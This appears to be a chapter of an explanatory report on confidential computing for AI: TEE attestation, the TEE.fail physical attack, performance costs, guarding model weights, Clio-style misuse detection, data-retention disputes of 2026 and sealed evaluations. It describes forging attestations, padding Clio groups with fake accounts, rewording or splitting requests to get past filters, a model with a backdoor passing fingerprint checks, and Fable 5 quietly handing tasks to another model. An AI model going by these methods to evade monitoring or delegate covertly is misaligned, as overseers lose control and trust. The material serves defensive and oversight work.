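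According to Cohere, every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner points out that it is unclear whether the check runs for each request or only when the machine starts. If it runs only at startup, a report from last week would not show that an attacker altered the machine yesterday. NVIDIA says attestation is typically a single check at startup, so it does not slow down individual requests.

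### What attestation leaves open

A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded a particular version of the software with particular security settings, but not that the software is free of errors. If the approved program has a flaw that lets one user read another's answers, the attestation will still be valid. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists such application flaws among the things its design does not cover.

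A standard attestation also doesn't show where the machine is. The same model of processor can produce a valid report in a guarded data centre or on somebody's workbench. Earlier work had put the price of equipment for spying on a processor's memory at around $170,000, so for years this seemed a minor worry.

### Attacks by someone with the machine in hand

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, which requires less than $1,000 of equipment. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes how they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory to watch the traffic. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, and the machine's owner normally has both.

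Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt the traffic, but the same data at the same location always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can see when a value repeats. The researchers used such patterns to recover secret keys, including one that Intel processors use to certify attestations. They took that key from a machine that Intel rated as fully up to date.

This was worse than reading the data on one server, because that key let the researchers sign false attestations for software running without any protection. They defeated the GPU check without breaking Nvidia's chips by presenting an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They could then run AI software outside any TEE while appearing to pass.

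The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail came weeks after two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, which also relied on devices attached to a server's memory. WireTap extracted an attestation key from SGX, an earlier Intel technology, and Battering RAM bypassed the memory protection of SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both attacks targeted older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5 memory that current servers use.

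Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to prevent physical attacks. SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue a fix for TEE.fail. Intel has also indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through a software update, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

The manufacturers' position is consistent with their documents, which had long warned that TEEs do not fully protect against physical access. But many customers buy TEEs because they do not want to trust the operator, who has physical access. Chuang and colleagues advise users to make sure they trust their cloud company, which is a much weaker assurance than a promise that not even the operator can read the data.

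The danger of these attacks depends on who physically controls the machine. Google's data centres have guards and cameras, and few employees could attach a device to a server unnoticed. The danger is much greater on networks where strangers supply the machines, as they did for the training of Covenant-72B. Several cryptocurrency networks accepted any machine with a valid attestation, and the researchers broke the protections of some of these networks.

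One remedy is to accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings. Apple's ledger of Google machines could serve this purpose, because a forged report from a processor outside the ledger should fail. Requiring attestations from two manufacturers also makes a single stolen key less useful. Neither measure would stop Google as a company from tampering with a server in the ledger, but Apple also tries to prevent anyone from steering a particular user's request to a particular server, which would limit what the tampering revealed.

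### The cost in speed

Nvidia advertises that its GPUs run at up to 98% of normal speed in confidential mode. Its measurements on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, ranged from 92.5% to 99%, depending on how long the requests were and how many ran at once.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found larger losses in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They work at Anonym, which is part of Mozilla, and tested an older Nvidia chip rented from Google. Mistral-7B produced 1,459 tokens per second in total without protection and 1,239 with it, a loss of 15%. They report the gap as 17.7% because they divide the difference by the lower figure.

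The table shows protected speed as a share of normal speed in each test.

| Test | Chips and model | Share of normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 chips, Qwen3.5-397B | 92.5–99% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Eight B200 chips, MiniMax-M2.7 | about 97% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 chip, Qwen3-8B | 61–65% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 chip, Mistral-7B | 85% |
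| Wang and colleagues | One H100 chip, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83% |

Another study of the H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), measured losses of only 4% to 8%. It also found that Intel's TEEs reduced throughput by less than 10% when running Llama 2 models without a GPU, though large models run slowly on ordinary processors even without a TEE.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, probably has an interest in good results, so their figure of 97% is not fully independent. Their paper is still useful because it shows where the delays occur. Arithmetic inside the GPU is hardly affected, but data and commands have to be encrypted when they cross from one chip to another, which takes time.

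Each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Producing one token may require 181 separate commands, which adds over 2 milliseconds. In a simplified test where the processor sent every command separately, a step took 2.6 milliseconds normally and 6.4 in confidential mode. When the software recorded the commands once and replayed them as a single batch, the step took 2.5 milliseconds normally and 2.6 in confidential mode. Ordinary software often lacks this adjustment and others, which explains the poor result for Qwen3-8B in the table.

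No software change can remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Reading a long prompt requires a lot of that traffic, while writing the answer requires less at a time. On MiniMax-M2.7, performance fell by about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 3% for answers of 2,048. GPUs communicate constantly during training, so training steps took 11% to 13% longer, or 24% longer when the chips used 8-bit numbers to save time.

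An average can also hide a sudden slowdown under heavy load. With 32 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-30B-A3B, Wang and colleagues measured a typical wait of 21 seconds for the first token in confidential mode, compared with 3 seconds normally, because only the confidential system had reached its capacity. A company that planned for Nvidia's 98% figure could find its service overloaded at busy times. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity and then testing with realistic traffic.

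### Privacy does not keep a service running

TEEs do not improve availability. Nvidia states that the operator can still shut down a protected program or refuse to start it. A power cut or a network fault like Cloudflare's would also stop a protected service, just as it would any other.

The protections may even add ways for a service to fail. Apple's phones do not send data to a node that fails the attestation check, and Google's servers do not connect to one another if the check fails. Blocking the connection is right for privacy, but a mistake in the list of approved fingerprints could cut users off from working machines.

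Repairs may also take longer, much as Cloudflare's own security checks slowed its staff in 2025. Apple has removed the remote access that engineers normally use during outages, since someone trying to rescue data from a failing server could accidentally copy users' requests. Its staff see only a limited set of measurements approved in advance. Confidential mode on Nvidia's chips also switches off the tools that show in detail what the GPU is doing. Neither company has published figures on how these restrictions affect the length of outages.

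### Alternatives that need less trust

Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation protect requests with mathematics instead of a manufacturer's chip, so either would make most of this hardware unnecessary. Homomorphic encryption lets the operator compute on requests while they stay encrypted. Multi-party computation divides the work among several companies, and it keeps the request private only if they do not collude to reconstruct it.

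Anderson and colleagues judge that, for large language models, homomorphic encryption is many orders of magnitude too slow and multi-party computation is also infeasible. Both methods can handle simple jobs such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern model takes millions to billions of times as much computation.

In the test by Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B produced about 28 tokens per second for each user without protection and 25 with a TEE. A method a thousand times slower than normal would need 35 seconds per token and nearly an hour for a 100-token answer, and "many orders of magnitude" implies an even longer wait.

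Running the model on the user's own device is practical today. Ana needs no attestation from a server, because her emails never leave the phone, and the model works without an internet connection. Researchers can buy the same phone and examine it, and Apple says it has no special access to the phones it sells. But some requests need models too large for a phone, which is why Apple built its cloud service. For those requests, the realistic choices are a TEE, an ordinary cloud service or not using AI at all.

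### Keeping a model's weights from thieves

The hardware can also protect the model from the operator. Someone who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Preventing theft is therefore a safety measure as well as a commercial one, at least for models that could help with serious attacks.

Suppose a hospital wants to run a developer's model on its own computers, so that patient records stay in the building. The developer delivers the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key. When the hospital's machine starts, it sends attestations for its processor and GPUs to a key service. The service checks them and releases the key into the machine's protected memory, where the machine decrypts the weights. The hospital's administrators can use the model, but the host software never holds a readable copy of the weights.

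The key service could also let the developer withdraw a local copy of the model, which the developer normally cannot do. If the machine needs a new key at every restart, the developer could refuse to supply one for a model that had proved dangerous. However, the hospital would then depend on the network, and a restart during a network failure would leave it without a model.

The physical attacks are a serious problem here because the hospital has the machine on its own premises and as much time as it needs. An honest hospital wouldn't try to steal the weights, but a company set up to steal them could pose as a customer. A history of TEE flaws on the website Unmitigated Risk lists another way to steal weights, a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted them by observing patterns in encrypted memory.

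Google is extending hardware protection to its own AI chips. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* describes the TPU 8tx, which Google and AMD call the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. The system is meant to isolate both customers' data and model weights during use. Google claims almost no loss of speed. Important security details remain unpublished.

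### Proving which model answered

Customers of a hosted model normally have to take the provider's word for which model they are using. This can matter for safety, as when testers found that Fable 5 had handed long tasks to Opus 4.8 partway through. A provider could also quietly substitute a cheaper model.

Attestation could let customers check that an answer came from the model they had tested, if the fingerprint covered the weights as well as the software. The TEE would fingerprint the weights as it loaded them, include that fingerprint and a public key in the attestation, and sign every answer with the matching private key. Apple's nodes already apply the same integrity protection to model files as to code. Cohere's reports cover the hardware, software and security policies behind each answer, and would need to identify the weights too.

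An agent that issues refunds could use such a check to stop whenever an unapproved model answered. The check would not detect an operator who had forged the attestation with a stolen key. It also would not show whether the approved model was safe, because a model with a backdoor still has a valid fingerprint.

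## Detecting misuse without reading users' conversations

Hardware that stops a cloud company from reading its customers' requests also stops it from noticing when a customer is planning an attack. One way to look for misuse is to analyze many conversations in aggregate. Anthropic's Clio system does this and has uncovered networks of spam accounts, but it is of little use for finding one dangerous person. The other way is to have software read every conversation and to restrict how much of the results people can see. That requires someone to store the conversations for a while, and in 2026 several large companies limited their use of Anthropic's models because Anthropic insisted on storing the conversations itself.

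### How Clio groups conversations

People send Claude millions of messages a day, far more than staff could read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., December 2024) was the first full description of the system. The table follows one conversation from a public dataset, in which somebody asks for a caption for a video about marketing.

| Step | What Clio does | Result for this conversation |
|---|---|---|
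| 1. Extract attributes | A Claude model summarises the request, and ordinary code counts things such as the number of turns | The user wants a social media caption about marketing for small businesses |
| 2. Group | A program puts similar summaries together | It joins other requests for captions |
| 3. Describe | A stronger model reads a sample of the group's summaries and writes a title | "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics" |
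| 4. Arrange | A model sorts the groups into broader categories | The group falls under digital marketing |
| 5. Display | Analysts browse the groups on a map or a tree | They see the title and the size of the group, but not the conversation |

To group the summaries, Clio turns each one into a long list of numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then uses k-means, a standard method that starts with k centres, assigns every summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps. There can be thousands of groups. Nobody has to decide in advance what to look for, so Clio can find uses that Anthropic had not thought of. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

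Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model that summarises a conversation is told to leave out private details, and so is the model that describes a group. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Finally, another model reads the descriptions and deletes any that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues don't give the minimum size, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) uses 50 conversations as an example.

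### How well it works

The researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects and tested whether Clio could work out how many belonged to each. Clio placed 94% correctly, compared with 5% for guessing, and did about as well in all 15 languages tested. On a second set, about subjects such as drug manufacture and academic cheating, accuracy was 84%. People also checked 200 real conversations against their summaries and found 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations, where the summary left out some of the requests.

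The privacy test used 5,000 real conversations, about 10% of which contained information that could identify a person or a small group. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and the group descriptions contained no such information.

A model graded the results of this test too. It was right on 98% of a set of examples with invented private details, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it may make the same kinds of mistakes as the models whose work it was checking.

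Researchers elsewhere have begun to test such systems for leaks. *CanaryBench* (2026) is a stress test for group summaries, and *CLIOPATRA* presents an attack meant to extract private information from them. An attacker can get around the minimum group size by opening many accounts. Suppose the minimum is 50 and Ana has asked about a very rare illness. Someone who opens 49 accounts and asks similar questions can bring the group up to the minimum. Any detail in the description that the attacker didn't write must then have come from Ana. The attacker would still have to see the description, and the other three measures might remove the detail.

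### The spam network, and what Anthropic switched off to find it

Clio found a large group of conversations in which many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded they were working together to produce spam, and removed them. In a second case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. In several cases, the wording varied enough that a simple search for matching text would have missed them, but Clio could still detect them because it groups conversations by meaning.

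Anthropic also ran Clio before the 2024 US elections and after first letting Claude operate a computer, when the company expected problems but could not predict which ones. It also uses Clio to check its classifiers, the automatic filters that flag harmful conversations. In one group of conversations involving unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers had flagged only 31%. They had also flagged requests for help with a CV and discussions of the combat strength of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons.

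However, the privacy results do not apply to these safety runs. When Anthropic looks for abuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it can trace results back to individual accounts. A small number of authorised employees see the results, and some of them may read the conversations in a suspicious group. Anthropic does not close accounts based on Clio's output alone. For safety work, Clio mainly helps Anthropic decide which conversations people should read. Nearly everyone else's conversations still go unread, but this is weaker protection than the privacy test supports.

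### Why group statistics miss a single user

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Clio might group a lone question about nerve agents with hundreds of questions about chemistry homework, and the group's title would describe the homework. In an ordinary run, Clio would discard any group small enough for the question to stand out.

Differential privacy (DP) turns this into a calculation. Suppose that a company releases statistics with a guarantee of ε per user and δ = 0, and an investigator uses them to test whether a bomb-maker called Dan is among the users. DP has no way of telling Dan from Ana, so the limit on membership inference protects him too, and the test's detection rate is at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate. At ε = 1 and 1% false alarms, the test detects Dan at most 2.7% of the time. (If an innocent user takes Dan's place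 in the comparison, that counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, and the limit is 7.4%.)

The limit loosens quickly when accounts work together, by the rule for groups that also weakened DP against poisoned documents.

| Accounts acting together | Highest possible detection rate at ε = 1 and 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 5 or more | No limit |

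A network of several hundred spam accounts can therefore show up clearly in statistics that reveal almost nothing about any one of them.

These figures do not apply to Clio, because its protections are not a DP guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues considered DP but found it hard to apply to detailed written descriptions. *Urania* (2025) presents a rival system that does have the guarantee, and claims to be the first to do so. To provide it, the system groups conversations with a private version of k-means and describes each group using only keywords that several conversations share, which gives analysts less detail. Because the table above applies to *Urania* in full, the system would be a poor way to catch Dan, though a sound way to publish how people use AI.

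### Letting software read each conversation

To identify misuse by a particular user, software has to examine that user's conversations. The main approaches differ in who else can read the conversations and in what happens when the software makes a mistake.

| Method | Who can read a conversation | How a false alarm comes to light | How missed misuse comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier inside a protected environment | Software; the company's staff get only a label | The customer checks its own copy and appeals | The customer searches its copy, if it kept one |
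| Keeping only flagged conversations | Staff who review the flags | A reviewer reads the text | Hardly ever, because the rest is gone |
| Keeping everything for a short time | Software, and staff who investigate | A reviewer reads the text and what came before it | Staff search the stored conversations again |
| Check on the user's own device | The user, unless the device reports a flag | The user sees the warning and complains | Hardly ever, because the company has no copy |

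Because dangerous users are rare, most of the people a classifier flags can be innocent. Suppose that 10 of a million users are planning an attack, and a classifier catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It flags about 1,009 people, of whom about 1,000 are innocent. Staff who read every flagged conversation would read the private conversations of those 1,000 people. If staff see only a label, they must either act on an alarm that is wrong 99% of the time or ignore it.

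A better classifier therefore helps privacy as well as safety. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that in OpenAI's early tests, a new filter for images of child sexual abuse found about as many abusive images as the old one while sending 48% fewer images to reviewers. When ChatGPT flags this kind of behaviour, it deletes the conversation and locks the user out for 24 hours, and repeated violations can lead to a police report.

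Outsiders know little about how often such decisions are wrong. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for its referral count. Without knowing how many conversations the company flagged, or how many referrals were justified, nobody can tell whether 200 is too many or too few. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

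Keeping only the conversations a classifier flags also hides the ones it misses. Anthropic could learn that its filters had caught just 31% of one kind of role-play because it still had the 69% they missed.

Checking for misuse on the user's device exposes the least information, because the conversation does not have to leave the device. But the user controls the device and can remove the check, or privately try different wordings until one passes. Much of the heavy use of AI also comes from companies' servers, where the customer would be running the check on itself. On-device checks are therefore better for warning people who might reconsider than for stopping determined attackers.

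### What the companies keep

The main laboratories had different rules for business customers in late 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models it considers risky enough for special treatment: Claude Fable and Claude Mythos in versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* describe the alternatives.

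| Service | Normal rule | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's covered models | Anthropic keeps requests and answers for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically | Longer for a safety investigation or a legal duty; zero retention for some customers, for a limited time |
| Anthropic's other models | The customer's existing agreement applies, which may mean zero retention | |
| OpenAI's API | Eligible customers can choose zero retention | OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child abuse, for manual review and reporting |
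| Google's Gemini | Zero retention under specific conditions | |

The 30-day rule also applies when a customer reaches the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Automated systems do the reviewing by default. Retention is separate from training, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees.

People with personal ChatGPT accounts have fewer choices. Zero data retention has never covered the Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

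### The disputes of 2026

Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule with Fable 5 in June. Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and announced on 19 August that it would continue to offer zero retention.

*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a consultant who works closely with Anthropic as saying that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule. They mainly feared that an AI company, even without training on their data, might learn how they work and build a competing product. By September, some had acted. Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* reports that Nvidia was using Anthropic's models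 only for less sensitive work, and that Booz Allen had barred its staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software. Palantir wanted an irrevocable promise of zero retention before it would offer the newest model to its own customers.

OpenAI has also faced a dispute over who reads conversations. *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (Konnath, 2026) describes a proposed class action that two ChatGPT users filed on 16 September. They allege that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI misled users about this. No court has yet tested these allegations. The case concerns ordinary users, who are not covered by OpenAI's promise to businesses.

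### Logs that the customer holds

Both companies have since moved towards the same compromise, in which the customer stores the conversations and the AI company's software searches them.

OpenAI's version is Private Safety Processing. The conversations stay on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Software looks for patterns across related requests. The Next Web gives an example in which several requests each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and, if it thinks OpenAI is wrong, can appeal by sharing the relevant conversations. A customer who can't share them for legal reasons has little other evidence to offer.

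The August announcement does not explain how software can search text that OpenAI's staff cannot decrypt. A trusted execution environment (TEE) would be the natural way to do this. The customer's key service could release the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation shows that it is running the approved classifier. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, argues for combining encryption, TEEs and attestation with strong safety checks, so that staff need not routinely read anything. The talk lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

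Anthropic's version is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can keep the logs in their own cloud account under their own keys, while Anthropic's software searches a moving window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on biological weapons or the use of stolen passwords. It sends flags straight to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything.

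Having customers investigate misuse works well when they are the victims. A bank, for example, wants to know if a thief is using an employee's account or an AI agent has gone beyond its instructions. It works less well for a company set up to develop a cyberweapon, which would be investigating itself. Anthropic's filters still check each request as it arrives, but they miss attacks spread over many requests. With OpenAI's label, someone outside the customer's company at least learns that something is wrong.

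Both designs also protect the customer's secrets better than those of its employees. If Ana asks her employer's AI system about her illness and the software raises a false alarm, a colleague may read the conversation, though she might have preferred that a stranger at Anthropic read it.

Neither system was widely available by the end of November. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), an article on the technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing in September, but only for a small group of companies. OpenAI was also testing Private Inference, which runs the model itself in protected hardware. Anthropic's system was in beta.

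### The arguments for and against keeping conversations

The best argument for keeping conversations is that some attacks can't be detected from a single request. If a filter stops 99% of attempts to get dangerous instructions, someone who rewords the request 300 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. A system that keeps no record of requests after answering them can't detect that someone is trying repeatedly.

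This example doesn't quite prove that the company needs to store text, because it could count how often it refuses each account. But counting refusals doesn't help when the attacker splits a project into innocent questions and spreads them over several accounts. Somebody then has to compare what the questions were about. Steven Swift of the security firm Suzu Labs, one of the experts Global Security Mag consulted, adds that developers need examples of new kinds of abuse before they can build filters against them. John Strand, who owns another security firm, points out that companies already keep logs of their email and databases, and that people once made the same complaints about cloud storage.

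Privacy advocates can reply that a log is dangerous whatever its purpose. Thieves can steal it, courts can demand it, and later management can find new uses for it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that safety monitoring is now closely connected to possible government access. Lawyers and hospitals also owe a duty of confidence to people who never agreed to Anthropic's terms. In Global Security Mag, Donald McFarlane of Xcape compares an AI company to someone who looks after another person's property and may use it only for the agreed purpose. The comparison fits poorly when a company can change its promise about data, as Anthropic did when it changed its rule in June.

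Careful attackers can also avoid monitoring by running open models on their own machines, as Strand advises customers with very sensitive data to do. Monitoring then mostly affects honest people and careless criminals. This objection is strongest for tasks that open models do well. For tasks that only the best hosted models can do, attackers have to use those models, which is a reason to limit retention to the most capable models, as Anthropic does.

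Storing logs with customers addresses many of the objections to central storage while keeping the text available for comparison. It does not settle whether anyone can check the software that searches the logs. A classifier that looks for biological weapons could later be changed to look for criticism of the government. Publishing the classifier, as Apple publishes most of its cloud software, would let customers see what it looks for, but would also let attackers practise evading it.

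### Testing a model that the tester may not see

Outside evaluators also have to test models they cannot fully inspect. A government institute may want to find out whether a model gives dangerous advice on biology, but the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, which someone could steal. The institute doesn't want to share its questions either, because they may be sensitive and the developer could train the model to pass the test.

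A trusted execution environment (TEE) can hold both the model and the test questions. Each side submits its material in encrypted form and approves the code that will run. The TEE then puts the questions to the model and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot of this with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, ran the test on Nvidia H100 chips with its own program, PySyft. The institute supplied a set of biology questions. The pilot showed that the procedure could work, but it put no valuable weights at risk because Anthropic supplied an open model in place of Claude.

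A later test used a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing organisation AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested it with unpublished questions. The testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. But the protected machines were in Google's cloud, so, given the physical attacks on TEEs, the secrecy of the questions depended partly on Google not tampering with its hardware. That assumption is reasonable in a pilot, but less so if failing the test could keep a product off the market.

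*Attestable Audits* (2025) extends the idea so that people who were not present at the test can check the result. The protected machine can sign a statement that a model with a particular fingerprint got a particular score on a set of questions. A customer could later check that the fingerprint matches the model it is using. The paper acknowledges that everyone still has to trust the makers of the hardware. The value of the score also depends on the quality of the questions.

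The same approach works for data. EleutherAI, a research group, let OpenMined's software examine an unpublished training dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes an earlier project, from 2023, in which outside researchers studied the effects of algorithms on the video site Dailymotion using viewing data that they never saw. Similar access could let outsiders measure a misuse classifier's error rate without seeing anyone's conversations, although none of these projects did that.

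An evaluator who can run only approved code will struggle to investigate an unexpected result. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces a different arrangement, in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. They will examine its monitoring systems as well as its models. This gives evaluators access that a sealed test would deny them, and it relies on agreements about confidentiality and publication instead of the sealed test's hardware.
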